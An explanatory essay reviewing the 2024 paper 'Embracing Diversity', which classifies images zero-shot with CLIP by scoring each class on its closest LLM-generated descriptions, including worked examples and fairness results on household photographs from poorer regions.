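# Moayeri's "Embracing Diversity": zero-shot image classification with many text vectors per class

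## Why one text vector per class fails the Arctic fox

A vision-language model (VLM) turns images and texts into vectors in one shared space, so a program can compare a picture with a caption by simple arithmetic. VLMs are often used for zero-shot classification, which sorts images into classes that the user gives only as text, with no labelled examples and no retraining. A user who wants to separate foxes from wolves types the two words. The standard method represents each class by a single vector computed from the class's name. In *Embracing Diversity*, Moayeri, Rabbat and colleagues (2024) argue that a single vector fits the unusual members of a class badly, and that a VLM should represent a class by many short descriptions of its varieties.

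Mazda Moayeri did the work as a summer intern in 2023 at FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, during a PhD at the University of Maryland. The other three authors, Michael Rabbat, Mark Ibrahim and Diane Bouchacourt, were FAIR researchers, and Ibrahim and Bouchacourt led the project jointly. They presented it in Rio de Janeiro in June 2024 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. The work suits that conference because a classifier can do well on average and still do badly on the same kinds of image every time, including photographs from poorer households and from some regions of the world. The experimental figures are for VLMs from 2021 to 2023.

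### From captions to a classifier

Most of the numbers below come from CLIP, a VLM that OpenAI released in 2021. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which outputs a vector called an embedding. Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, measures how well they match. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In each step of this training, called contrastive training, the researchers took a batch of N = 32,768 image-text pairs and adjusted both encoders to raise the similarity of the N true pairs and lower that of the N² − N mismatched ones.

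Nothing in that procedure involves classes. To get a classifier out of it, the researchers reused the matching ability. For ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, the recipe is:

1. Put the class name into 80 hand-written templates, such as "a photo of a fox" or "a drawing of a fox".
2. Embed all 80 sentences, average the embeddings and rescale the result to length 1. This is the class vector.
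3. Embed the image and pick the class whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to it.

A single template raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points over the bare class name, and averaging the full set of 80 added another 3.5. The program stores only the average for each class, so classifying an image takes no more computation or memory than with one template. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% on ImageNet, matching the original ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on 1.28 million labelled photographs. The one-vector method is therefore a strong baseline, and any case against it has to rest on more detailed results than overall accuracy.

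The templates mostly vary the picture (a drawing, a toy, a low-resolution photo). None of them mentions a variety of fox.

### The fox that looks like a wolf

Moayeri and colleagues found that standard zero-shot classification was right 84.5% of the time on typical foxes and 52.0% of the time on Arctic foxes. An Arctic fox is white and thick-furred, and its image embedding tends to be closer to the text embedding of "wolf" than to that of "fox". Red wolves have the opposite problem, with image embeddings that tend to be closer to "fox".

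A flat, made-up example makes the geometry concrete. Let the vector for "fox" point at 0° and the vector for "wolf" at 90°, and let photographs of Arctic foxes point at 60°. Such a photograph has a similarity of cos 60° = 0.50 to "fox" and cos 30° = 0.87 to "wolf", so the classifier answers "wolf". The border between the classes lies at 45°, and every image on the far side of it is lost, however many foxes live there. (Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, and CLIP's image-text similarities mostly lie between 0.1 and 0.3, but the border is just as straight.)

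The Arctic fox is one of several such cases. King penguins were classified as birds 46% of the time, while accuracy for the bird class was 96%. Pipe organs were classified as keyboard instruments 50% of the time, compared with 75.5% accuracy for that class. Accuracy also dropped for deflated balloons and unpaved streets.

These examples were hand-picked, so they don't establish a general pattern. "Embracing Diversity" therefore tested whether ImageNet classes with more varied images have lower accuracy. It measured a class's diversity as the variance of its image embeddings, which is the average squared distance between each image's embedding and the class's mean embedding. Because this variance depends on the encoder, it was computed with three encoders, and each set of values was compared with the accuracies of three classifiers. The classifiers were CLIP in the standard zero-shot setting;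 DINO, an image model trained without labels, with an added classification layer fitted to ImageNet; and a vision transformer, a common type of image network, trained on ImageNet's labels. All three represent each class with one vector. The correlations between diversity and accuracy were as follows.

| Encoder used to measure diversity | CLIP's accuracy | DINO's accuracy | Label-trained model's accuracy |
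|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | −0.28 | −0.51 | −0.43 |
| DINO | −0.37 | −0.54 | −0.48 |
| Label-trained model | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.65 |

All nine correlations are negative, and "Embracing Diversity" calls them all strong, which overstates the −0.28. That correlation accounts for about 8% of the variation in accuracy between classes, while one of −0.72 accounts for about half. The −0.28 is also the result closest to the paper's subject, CLIP classifying on its own embeddings, and CLIP has the weakest correlation in every row.

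Poor class names may explain some of the scatter in the relation between diversity and accuracy, since zero-shot accuracy depends on the name as well as on the images. Radford and colleagues point out that ImageNet uses "crane" for both a bird and a building machine. The test doesn't show that diversity causes the errors, since a class full of cluttered or mislabelled photographs would also have high variance and low accuracy. It supports only the claim that diverse classes tend to do worse under one vector, and that this holds well beyond CLIP.

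### When one vector is enough

Plenty of classifiers with one vector per class work very well, so the paper needs an account of when the arrangement succeeds. The appendix gives one. Take an image embedding x from class i, with class vector cᵢ, and a rival class vector cⱼ. The classifier gets the image right if, for every rival,

$$x \cdot c_i - x \cdot c_j = \|x\|\,\|c_i - c_j\|\cos(x,\; c_i - c_j) > 0.$$

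Lengths are never negative, so an image is classified correctly only if its vector has a positive cosine with the difference between its own class vector and the rival's. Subtraction cancels whatever the two class vectors share, so fur, four legs and pointed ears don't help tell a fox from a wolf. The features that remain must therefore be unique to the class and present in every member. If what remains for "fox" is largely reddish fur, the Arctic fox is misclassified.

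Ordinary training on labels promotes both conditions. It pulls all the fox images towards the fox vector, and so towards each other. It also moves the fox vector towards whatever separates foxes from the other classes.

Contrastive training does not group images by class. Radford and colleagues compare each training step to a dataset of 32,768 classes with one example each. If a batch contains an Arctic fox on the ice and a red fox in a garden, each with its own caption, training pushes each photograph away from the other's caption. This suits an embedding meant to describes images in detail, but it does not help to place all foxes together. The text encoder also computes each class vector separately, so the vector for "fox" is the same whether the alternative is "wolf" or "lorry", and it is not adjusted to the features that distinguish the two classes.

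The table of correlations does not directly support this argument. If contrastive training were the main cause, one might expect the correlation between diversity and errors to be strongest for CLIP, but it is weakest. This result is still compatible with the argument, because a correlation measures how tight a relation is, not how steep. A second experiment on the fox provides better evidence. Moayeri and colleagues kept CLIP's image embeddings fixed and trained a classification layer on them with labelled images, deliberately including few Arctic foxes. The zero-shot classifier was as biased against Arctic foxes as a trained one whose fox images were only 3% Arctic.

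That result shows that typing the word "fox" yields a vector about as lopsided as one learned from a badly skewed dataset. But the trained classifier also has just one vector per class and uses the same embeddings, so some of the errors on Arctic foxes come from where the text encoder puts the vector. A better-placed single vector would recover part of the lost accuracy, but the zero-shot setting provides no labelled images with which to place it.

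### Naming the attribute

"Embracing Diversity" next tests whether CLIP does better on unusual instances when the query names what is unusual about them. It uses datasets with labelled attributes, which are short descriptions of how members of a class can differ, such as "Arctic" or "molten". The members of a class that share an attribute form a subpopulation. For each subpopulation, the paper ranks images by similarity to the plain class name ("cake") and again by similarity to the name with its attribute ("molten cake"). It scores both rankings by average precision, which is high when the images being sought rank above the others.

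The longer name gave higher average precision for the vast majority of subpopulations, often by a wide margin. Adding "molten" to "cake" raised it by more than 40 points. The gains tended to be largest for instances that look unlike typical members of their class.

The test is fair to the plain class name in one important respect. The images that were supposed to rank low all came from *other* classes, so "cake" scored worse because it ranked things that are not cakes above molten cakes, not because it failed to tell molten cakes from dry ones. The test is limited, though, because it used the true attributes, taken from the datasets' own labels. A zero-shot classifier doesn't have those labels, so it needs many candidate descriptions for every class, without knowing which of them fits a given image. It then needs a rule for combining many similarities into one score, and the earlier remedies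 use different rules.

### Earlier remedies, and what averaging does to them

Mall, Hariharan and Bala raised this objection before Moayeri's paper, in *Zero-shot Learning Using Multimodal Descriptions* (2022). They were criticizing an earlier style of zero-shot learning, in which an expert describes each new class with a list of attributes. In their example, the American goldfinch, breeding males are bright yellow with a black cap, breeding females are dull yellow with an olive cap, and males outside the breeding season are brown. A single list for all of these describes an "average" bird and is too vague to identify a real one. They let the expert write a separate list for each form, which raised accuracy by about 5% on a standard set of bird photographs. Their system still needed the expert, and it had to learn from labelled images of other classes.

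Large language models then replaced experts in writing the text for each class. Menon and Vondrick (2022), in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to list the visual features of each class, such as a hen's beak and feathers. Their method, DCLIP, scores a class by the mean similarity between the image and all of that class's descriptions. Pratt, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *What does a platypus look like?*, had GPT-3 write whole sentences, 50 per class for ImageNet, and averaged their embeddings into one class vector, exactly as CLIP does with its templates. Using the same version of CLIP on ImageNet, they measured an accuracy of 76.69% for their own sentences, 75.54% for the 80 templates and 75.00% for DCLIP. Menon and Vondrick had reported a gain of three to five points on ImageNet, but they were comparing against the class name alone.

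Both methods begin with many vectors and end, in effect, with one. For embeddings of length 1, the mean of an image's similarities to several vectors equals its dot product with the average of those vectors:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n} x \cdot v_m = x \cdot \bar{v}.$$

DCLIP's border between two classes is as straight as CLIP's. CLIP, like Pratt and colleagues, averages the vectors first, which only divides DCLIP's score by the length of the average vector. That length is smaller when the descriptions point in many directions, so a varied class gets a slightly higher score.

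The increase may not be enough for the fox class to win. In the flat example, suppose the fox class has three vectors: "fox" and "red fox" at 0°, and "Arctic fox" at 60°, the same angle as the photographs. The three similarities are 0.50, 0.50 and 1.00. Their mean is 0.67, and averaging the vectors first gives 0.76. "Wolf" still wins with 0.87, even though one of the fox vectors is a perfect match. Each additional description of an ordinary fox lowers the fox score further.

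If averaging blurs the descriptions this much, their content should hardly matter. Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) found something close to that in *Waffling around for Performance*. Their method, WaffleCLIP, replaces GPT-3's descriptions with random words ("foot loud") or random characters and averages as before. Across eight datasets it scored 58.57%, against 58.56% for DCLIP and 57.34% for plain CLIP. Content still mattered somewhat, since giving each class another class's descriptions cut DCLIP's score to 55.03%. But most of the benefit seemed to come from averaging over many phrasings, regardless of their content.

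The same paper also reports a result that favors averaging. When each class was scored by its single best-matching description instead, DCLIP's accuracy over eleven datasets fell from 56.05% to 54.74%, slightly below plain CLIP. The paper concludes that CLIP could not use the extra meaning in the descriptions. Another possible explanation is that DCLIP's descriptions were unsuited to this kind of scoring. They mostly list features of the typical class member, so the best match among them reveals no variety within the class, and relying on one match lets a single chance similarity decide the answer. *Making Better Mistakes in CLIP-Based Zero-Shot Classification with Hierarchy-Aware Language Prompts* (2025) still merges a class's prompts into one embedding, and its method performs better overall that way than by combining the scores of separate prompts.

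Menon and Vondrick departed from averaging once. Both CLIP and their own method recognised mainly Western weddings, so they wrote extra sets of descriptions by hand, with a dashiki or a kimono in place of the tuxedo, and classified an image as a wedding if *any* set outscored the other classes. Accuracy on weddings from other cultures rose significantly, but they had fixed only one class, and they already knew what was missing from it.

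*CHiLS* (Novack, McAuley and colleagues, 2023) generalized the idea. It replaces each class with a list of its subclasses, taken from an existing hierarchy or from GPT-3, and classifies the image among all the subclasses at once. It then multiplies each subclass's probability by that of its parent class, picks the largest product and returns the parent. A strong match with "Arctic fox" can therefore be enough to classify an image as a fox. The gains were large with the true subclasses. On CIFAR20, a dataset with vague classes such as "large man-made outdoor things", accuracy rose from 59.6% to 85.3%. With subclasses from GPT-3 it reached only 65.0%, and on most other datasets they added less than two points.

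CHiLS also assumes that the subclasses exclude one another. It computes their probabilities with a softmax, which makes them sum to 1, so the probability of one description can rise only if others fall. This works well for dog breeds but poorly for attributes, because "Arctic fox", "white fox" and "fox in snow" can all be true of one photograph, and the softmax divides the probability among them. Moayeri and colleagues wanted correct descriptions to support each other and irrelevant ones to be ignored, so their rule averages an image's similarities to only the few closest vectors of each class.

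## How the method classifies a puréed pear

Moayeri and colleagues found that standard zero-shot CLIP correctly classified 97.3% of typical pears, 45.2% of peeled pears and 30.3% of puréed pears. To classify a puréed pear, their method first asks a language model to list the ways pears can look and turns each answer into a text vector. It then scores the class "pear" using only the few vectors closest to the image.

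### Asking a language model about pears

The language model is Vicuna-13b, an open-source chatbot with 13 billion parameters. It gets five prompts for each class, each with a request to keep list items to three words. These are the prompts for "pear", with some of the answers:

| List | Some of the answers | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds | Bartlett, Bosc, D'Anjou | "List 16 different kinds of pear" |
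| States | whole pear, pear slices, pear chunks | "List 10 different ways in which a pear may appear in an image" |
| Descriptors | round shape, glossy skin, green or brown color | "List useful features for distinguishing a pear in an image" |
| Co-occurring objects | leaves, stem, branches | "In an image of a pear, list 10 other objects that may also appear" |
| Backgrounds | fruit basket, still life painting, candy dish | "List ten different locations in which a pear may appear in an image" |

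CHiLS had already used kinds, and DCLIP had used descriptors. "Embracing Diversity" adds the other three lists, of which "states" is the most likely to include a purée. Some answers are poor (a stem is part of a pear, not another object), and many don't apply to a given image. For example, a purée has no glossy skin.

Other lists are the same for every class. They cover income levels, the continents, and the five most populous countries on each continent. A final list comes from a two-step query called "auto-global". Vicuna first lists 16 general ways in which two instances of one object may look different, such as size, age or cleanliness, and then gives up to four common adjectives for each. The published list has 15 headings with four words each, including "dirty, clean, spotless, grimy" and "rough, smooth, soft, hard". Some of the words, such as "plaid", don't suit a pear, but the list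 also supplies "smooth pear". For one pear image that the standard method labelled "moss", the four best matches were "pear smoothie", "pear juice", "smooth pear" and "pear puree".

Auto-global was consistently among the lists that raised accuracy most, which is odd because it is the list least related to any particular class. WaffleCLIP had shown that even random words help when a classifier averages over them. The paper doesn't test top-k scoring with random adjectives, which would show how much the meaning of the auto-global words matters.

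Each description includes only one attribute, because VLMs often fail on combined concepts. The class can have a vector for puréed pears and another for pears in a bowl, but none for puréed pears in a bowl. Each vector is an average over CLIP's 80 templates, so the method still averages over ways of wording a caption but no longer over varieties of the object.

Moayeri and colleagues checked 300 of Vicuna's answers by hand. They found none inaccurate and 2.7% uninformative, such as "size" to describe a dog. With a sample of 300, the true rate of inaccurate answers could still be as high as about 1%, which would mean a few wrong descriptions for a class that has hundreds.

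*Embracing Diversity* tests the method on CLIP and on BLIP-2, a VLM that Salesforce released in 2023, and says that the BLIP-2 model it used already contains Vicuna. The original BLIP-2, which Li, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced in *BLIP-2*, connected an image encoder to OPT and FlanT5 language models instead. Dai, Li and colleagues (2023) trained Vicuna versions for *InstructBLIP* because the original release had none, and the remark probably refers to one of these. The difference matters a little because the paper presents text generation as an ability that some VLMs already have and rarely use, whereas a user of CLIP or the original BLIP-2 has to add Vicuna separately.

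### From hundreds of similarities to one score

Let $V_c$ be the set of vectors for class c, and let $N_k(x,c)$ be the k of them that are closest to the image embedding x. The class's score is the mean of those k similarities:

$$s_c(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{v \in N_k(x,c)} \cos(x, v).$$

The classifier picks the class with the highest score. Moayeri and colleagues set k = 16, and each class has hundreds of vectors. If k is 1, only the best description counts, and if k covers all the vectors, the rule is the same as DCLIP's averaging.

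Averaging over a fixed group of vectors gives a straight border, but here the group changes with the image. Choosing the k closest vectors amounts to trying every group S of k vectors, with average $\bar{v}_S$, and keeping the highest result:

$$s_c(x) = \max_{S \subseteq V_c,\; |S| = k} x \cdot \bar{v}_S.$$

Each class has many possible average vectors, and different ones apply in different regions of the space. The border between two classes therefore consists of flat pieces that meet at corners, and a class can occupy several separate regions. The flat example has "fox" at 0° and "wolf" at 90°. If we add "red wolf" at 30° and "Arctic fox" at 60°, the classifier with k = 1 predicts "fox" up to 15°, "wolf" from 15° to 45°, "fox" from 45° to 75°, and "wolf" beyond 75°. One vector per class allows at most one border between 0° and 90°, so no placement of the two vectors could reproduce these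 three borders.

### Two invented photographs

Suppose each class has only four vectors. A photograph of puréed pear has a similarity of 0.22 to "pear", 0.20 to "sliced pear", 0.21 to "pear in a bowl" and 0.31 to "puréed pear". Its similarities to "moss", "green moss", "soft moss" and "moss on a roof" are 0.25, 0.25, 0.27 and 0.20.

A second photograph shows a smooth cushion of moss. Its similarities to the moss vectors, in the same order, are 0.30, 0.29, 0.28 and 0.22. Its similarities to the pear vectors are 0.20, 0.19, 0.21 and, by bad luck, 0.31 for "puréed pear". All these numbers are made up, though they lie in CLIP's usual range. The rules give these scores:

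| Rule | Purée photo: pear / moss | Answer | Moss photo: pear / moss | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class names alone | 0.220 / 0.250 | moss (wrong) | 0.200 / 0.300 | moss |
| Mean of all four | 0.235 / 0.243 | moss (wrong) | 0.228 / 0.273 | moss |
| k = 3 | 0.247 / 0.257 | moss (wrong) | 0.240 / 0.290 | moss |
| k = 2 | 0.265 / 0.260 | pear | 0.260 / 0.295 | moss |
| k = 1 | 0.310 / 0.270 | pear | 0.310 / 0.300 | pear (wrong) |

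The purée matches one description very well and the others badly, so it needs a small k. The moss matches three of its own descriptions well and is misclassified only if one accidental match can decide the answer, so only k = 2 classifies both correctly.

At the method's actual setting of k = 16, a single description that scores 0.08 higher than the one it displaces raises the class's score by only 0.005. The score rises more when several descriptions fit the purée, as "pear smoothie", "pear juice" and "pear puree" do, so near-duplicates in Vicuna's lists are useful.

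### Trading overall accuracy for the worst classes

Moayeri and colleagues measured the same pattern on real images. They varied k from 1 to 128 and compared overall accuracy with mean accuracy on the worst 5% of classes. As k fell from full averaging, both figures rose at first, and the worst classes gained much more. Below some point, overall accuracy began to drop while accuracy on the worst classes kept improving. The invented photographs suggest that lowering k at first corrects errors on unusual images while causing few new ones, and that lowering it further causes ordinary images to be misclassified because of chance matches. The worst classes tend to be the diverse ones, so they gain more because they contain more of the unusual images.

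A mixing weight λ allows finer adjustment. The class score becomes

$$(1-\lambda)\, s_c(x) + \lambda\, \overline{s}_c(x),$$

where $\overline{s}_c(x)$ is the mean similarity to all of the class's vectors. Setting λ = 0 gives pure top-k scoring and λ = 1 gives full averaging. In the invented example, k = 1 fails on the moss photograph when used alone, but any λ between about 0.19 and 0.84 makes it right on both images. In the paper's experiment, varying λ improved the worst classes by a larger margin than varying k did, and adjusting the two together could give the best results on both measures.

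The paper shows the trade-off for the worst 5% of classes because the effect is clearest there. It is weaker for the worst 10% and 20%. For the main results, the researchers tried only k = 8 and k = 16, got similar accuracies, and kept 16 because it was marginally better, so those results don't depend on a careful search. But tuning k and λ takes labelled images, which a zero-shot user doesn't have, so a practitioner who wants a particular balance would have to guess the values or collect labels.

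### Adding one type of attribute at a time

The method uses longer attribute lists and a different scoring rule from its predecessors, so comparing complete methods can't show which change helps. To separate the two effects, Moayeri and colleagues added attributes one type at a time and scored the same lists with three rules. With top-k scoring, accuracy kept improving as the lists grew, with sizable gains on the worst classes. It levelled off with averaging, where the last three types added almost nothing, and fell with the CHiLS rule.

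Much of this is due to how the scores are averaged. If a class has 200 vectors and one fits an image 0.10 better than the rest, that vector raises the full average by only 0.0005 but a top-16 score by about 0.006. Adding a description can also lower the full average, but it can never lower a top-k score, because only the k closest descriptions count. CHiLS does worse as the lists grow because they contain more overlapping descriptions, which its softmax handles badly.

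Adding vectors can't lower a rival class's score either, so a class with many more vectors than its rivals has more chances to match an image by accident. The prompts limit this problem by asking for a fixed number of items in most lists. "Embracing Diversity" says that top-k scoring effectively ignores irrelevant descriptions, but this is true only when the VLM gives them low similarities. For example, "puréed pear" decided the answer for the moss photograph at k = 1, although it was irrelevant to the image.

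Another comparison suggests that the longer lists help. CHiLS without the softmax is top-k scoring with k = 1 and only the list of kinds. On ImageNet, this reduced version did no better than the full method, either overall or on the worst classes.

### Averaging vectors or averaging similarities

Even full averaging gives diverse classes a small bonus if the classifier averages the vectors, as CLIP does, and not the similarities, as DCLIP does. For an image embedding x and n text vectors, all of length 1, averaging the vectors first gives

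$$\cos(x, \bar{v}) = \frac{x \cdot \bar{v}}{\|\bar{v}\|} = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos(x, v_i)}{\|\bar{v}\|}.$$

The divisor is the length of the average vector, which depends on how alike the vectors are. If $\bar{c}$ is the mean cosine between pairs of different vectors, then

$$\|\bar{v}\|^2 = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{n-1}{n}\,\bar{c}.$$

Suppose that $\bar{c}$ is 0.7 for the four pear vectors and 0.8 for the four moss vectors. The mean vectors then have lengths 0.88 and 0.92. Dividing the purée photograph's averages by these lengths gives 0.267 for pear and 0.263 for moss, so the photograph is classified as pear without top-k selection. The moss photograph is still classified as moss.

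Unlike top-k selection, this bonus raises every photograph's pear score by the same percentage, whether or not the photograph resembles an unusual pear, so some borderline images of other things will be classified as pears. Moayeri and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they repeated their experiment with averaged vectors. Accuracy on the worst classes rose. Overall accuracy rose slightly near full averaging but fell for the vast majority of values of λ.

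### What it costs to run

Vicuna generates its lists only once for each task. After that, the only extra work per image is computing more similarities, which is very fast. With 1,000 classes and, say, 200 descriptions each, a program compares each image with 200,000 vectors instead of 1,000 and needs 200 times the memory to store them. The preparation takes more computation than the paper's short discussion of efficiency suggests. At that scale, Vicuna answers 5,000 class prompts, and with 80 templates per description, the text encoder has to process 16 million sentences before the program can classify the first image.

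In its appendix, "Embracing Diversity" promises to release all the code. Moayeri long listed it as coming "soon", but no release seems to have followed. The prompts and the formula are enough to rebuild the method but not to reproduce its reported numbers exactly, because Vicuna samples its answers partly at random, so a new run would produce different lists.

### Later tests of nearest descriptions

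Averaging is still usual, and *Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models* (2025) calls merging a class's prompts into one vector "a common practice". In *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2025) compared averaging with keeping each class's vectors separate. They used SigLIP 2, a much stronger VLM than the CLIP of 2021. They put the 1,000 ImageNet class names into eight templates and found each image's nearest neighbours among the 8,000 text embeddings. Choosing the class of the single nearest text, which is top-k scoring with k = 1, gave 83.87% accuracy. A majority vote among the nearest 11 gave 84.44%, and averaging each class's eight vectors gave 85.09%.

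This result counts against k = 1 more than against the idea of many vectors. The eight texts for a class describe styles of picture, such as origami or a video game, rather than varieties of the object, so choosing among them does little to help classify an Arctic fox. Yet using the true label to pick the best template for each image would have reached 91.96% accuracy. A real classifier doesn't have the true label, and some of the gain comes from having eight tries, but a good selection rule would have room to improve on the average. Finding one is hard because a text can match an image for reasons unrelated to the text's meaning. The origami template gave the labelled class for 84% of images labelled "polecat", against 52% for the next best template, although ImageNet has no origami polecats. Only 32% of the images in that class are correctly labelled.

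*Beyond Templates* (2026) tested voting on aerial and satellite images, using descriptions written by a language model. It ranked the descriptions of all classes together and chose the class with the most descriptions among the k nearest to the image. The best k varied from one VLM to another, the gains were modest at most, and the paper recommends averaging as the default. Voting is cruder than top-k scoring because it ignores how close each match is. With k = 3, the invented purée would be misclassified however well "puréed pear" fitted, because the other two of its three nearest texts belong to another class. Both this test and the one on SigLIP 2 also compared the rules by overall accuracy, on which averaging does best, rather than by accuracy on unusual members of a class.

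The wording of the descriptions may matter less than the effort spent on it suggests. The method in *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) selects each class's attributes from images instead of asking a language model for them. All the description-based methods compared in that paper scored within about a point of one another when the prompt also contained the class name. The paper's method weights every selected attribute equally by default, so the result doesn't show whether better descriptions would help a rule that picks the closest ones.

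*Attribute-based Visual Reprogramming for Vision-Language Models* (Cai, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes the method most similar to top-k scoring. It leaves CLIP unchanged and trains a pattern of noise, added around the edge of the image, to make CLIP's classifications more accurate. In each round of training, the method finds the k attributes nearest to each image and adjusts the noise to fit them. It uses several attributes so that no single one has too much influence, which is also why the pear example uses k = 2 rather than k = 1. The method beat other ways of training such noise on 12 datasets, but it learns from labelled images, so these results don't show that using the nearest attributes is enough in the zero-shot setting.

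## Household objects from poorer homes as a test of fairness

Moayeri says the work uncovers "a fairness issue" with standard zero-shot classification. Fairness here means that accuracy should not differ much between subpopulations, such as Arctic and red foxes or stoves from rich and poor countries. None of the tests sorts people by gender, skin colour or any other trait, though D3G, a method published in December 2025, applies a similar idea to people. In these tests, unfairness affects people through the objects they own. For example, a phone app that describes a room to a blind user is less useful in a home whose stove it can't recognize.

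Moayeri and colleagues report overall accuracy, as well as accuracy on the region and the income group where each method does worst. They also report average accuracy over the worst 20% of classes and over the worst 20% of subpopulations. All of these figures can rise without accuracy becoming more even, if accuracy on everything else rises just as much, so the gap between worst-group and overall accuracy also matters.

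### The gap between Europe and Africa

Bouchacourt and Ibrahim, who co-wrote "Embracing Diversity", had already helped to measure regional gaps in accuracy in *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2023), which tested 98 image models on two collections of household photographs, Dollar Street and GeoDE. Models that did better on ImageNet also did better on Dollar Street, but their accuracy rose almost twice as fast on European homes as on African ones. The gap between the two continents more than tripled from the weakest models to the strongest. On GeoDE, the gap had no clear relation to ImageNet accuracy. For the best CLIP model, the gap was 17.0 points on Dollar Street and 6.5 on GeoDE.

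Moayeri and colleagues credit this work with also finding a gap by income, but its main subject is region. The conference version, *Does Progress on Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Performance on Crowdsourced, Global Data?* (2024), controls for income by comparing European and African homes within the same income quarter. CLIP was 6.6 points less accurate on the African homes in one quarter and 8.7 points less accurate in another, so income doesn't explain the whole regional gap.

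Gaviria Rojas, Diamos and colleagues, who prepared Dollar Street for machine learning, provide more direct evidence on income. In *The Dollar Street Dataset*, they tested seven older types of classifier, all trained on ImageNet, and counted an answer as right if the correct class was among the classifier's top five. Average accuracy was 18.0% in the poorest quarter, 34.1% and 44.7% in the middle two, and 57.4% in the richest.

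### Two collections of photographs

Dollar Street began as a project of Gapminder, a Swedish foundation that sent photographers to 404 homes in 63 countries. They spent up to a day in each home and photographed as many as 289 everyday items, from toothbrushes to stoves. The dataset has 38,479 images, and the homes' monthly incomes range from $26.99 to $19,671. These incomes are estimates of what each adult consumes, including food that the family grows, adjusted for local prices.

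The labels depend on what an object is used for. In a home where people clean their teeth with their hands, a photograph of a hand may have the labels "hand palm" and "toothbrush". No description of a toothbrush is likely to fit that image, so better descriptions can't correct every error on images from poorer homes. Such cases are probably rare, since *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023) counts only 638 images with more than one label.

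*GeoDE* (Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues, 2023) is larger and easier than Dollar Street. It contains 61,940 photographs of 40 kinds of object from more than 4,500 paid contributors, spread almost evenly over six world regions. Contributors were asked to photograph a single, well-lit object that filled at least a quarter of the picture. Even so, a small version of CLIP scored 85.8% on images from Europe and 78.7% on images from Africa. It recognized 95% of stoves from the Americas and 67% of those from East Asia. GeoDE probably misses many of the poorest households because its contributors sent their photographs through an app, whereas Dollar Street also includes homes without internet access.

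Before using Dollar Street, Moayeri and colleagues dropped one of any two class names that had almost the same CLIP text embedding, such as "toilet" and "bathroom/toilet". They don't explain how they formed the income groups, but their examples include "roof from a low income country", which suggests that they grouped homes by country. If so, a rich household in a poor country counts as poor, and the test measures the effect of household income less precisely than Dollar Street's own income figures would allow.

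### What top-k scoring gained

The full set of tests covers 17 datasets. Eight have labelled subpopulations: Dollar Street, GeoDE, four subsets of ImageNet with known subclasses, and two tasks built from photographs of objects in different states, such as sliced or diced. The other nine have no such labels and served as held-out tests: ImageNet, four variants of it, and collections of food, flowers, aircraft and pets. All figures in the table are percentages, and "top-k" is the method that averages the 16 closest descriptions.

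| Test | Standard | DCLIP | WaffleCLIP | CHiLS | Top-k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street, worst income group, CLIP | 34.76 | 32.91 | 34.97 | 33.90 | 37.21 |
| Dollar Street, worst income group, BLIP-2 | 31.89 | 32.03 | 33.05 | 32.37 | 32.78 |
| GeoDE, worst region, CLIP | 86.63 | 88.14 | 89.06 | 87.90 | 89.12 |
| GeoDE, worst region, BLIP-2 | 87.95 | 88.19 | 88.85 | 87.99 | 89.07 |
| Eight datasets, both VLMs, overall | 73.22 | 72.65 | 73.36 | 74.13 | 74.75 |
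| Eight datasets, both VLMs, worst 20% of subpopulations | 33.10 | 32.72 | 33.34 | 34.80 | 35.77 |
| Nine held-out datasets, CLIP, overall | 60.74 | 61.64 | 61.05 | 31.41 | 62.55 |
| Nine held-out datasets, BLIP-2, overall | 53.29 | 53.16 | 53.57 | 53.57 | 53.85 |

With CLIP, top-k scoring beat every other method on every Dollar Street measure. Accuracy on the worst income group was 2.45 points higher than with the standard method. Moayeri and colleagues describe this gain as "a 9% average relative gain over baselines", which is easy to misread as nine percentage points. The 9% is the average of four relative gains: 7.0% over the standard method, 13.1% over DCLIP, 6.4% over WaffleCLIP and 9.8% over CHiLS. DCLIP and CHiLS did worse than the standard method on this measure, so including them raises the average.

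Overall accuracy on Dollar Street also rose, from 51.51% to 52.70%, so the gap between overall accuracy and accuracy on the worst income group shrank only from 16.75 points to 15.49.

The method helped more where the standard classifier almost always failed. On Dollar Street, a subpopulation is one class at one income level, and mean accuracy on the worst 20% of these rose from 11.01% to 15.05%. That is a relative gain of 37%, but the classifier still got about 85% of those images wrong. Some groups of images gained far more in percentage points. In an example the researchers chose to show where their method helps, accuracy on books from lower-middle-income countries rose from 50.77% to 64.62%, while accuracy on all books rose from 67.34% to 72.98%, so the gap roughly halved. Accuracy on roofs from low-income countries, another of their examples, rose from 65.48% to 73.81%, but the standard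 method was already about as accurate on those roofs as on roofs in general.

The BLIP-2 results are much weaker. Accuracy on the worst income group rose by only 0.89 points and stayed below WaffleCLIP's. The gap to overall accuracy grew slightly, from 19.02 points to 19.18. The calculation behind the 9% figure gives 1.4% for BLIP-2. The method still helped with some hard cases, raising accuracy on the worst 20% of subpopulations from 11.33% to 13.61%. But the income gap results differ from CLIP's, although the paper calls the BLIP-2 results similar. Two VLMs are too few to show which result is typical.

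### Random words do nearly as well on GeoDE

With CLIP on GeoDE, WaffleCLIP raised accuracy on the worst region from 86.63% to 89.06%, even though its random words contain no information about regions or varieties of stove. Top-k scoring reached 89.12%. If the test used all of GeoDE, each region has about 10,300 photographs, so the difference of 0.06 points between the two methods is about six photographs.

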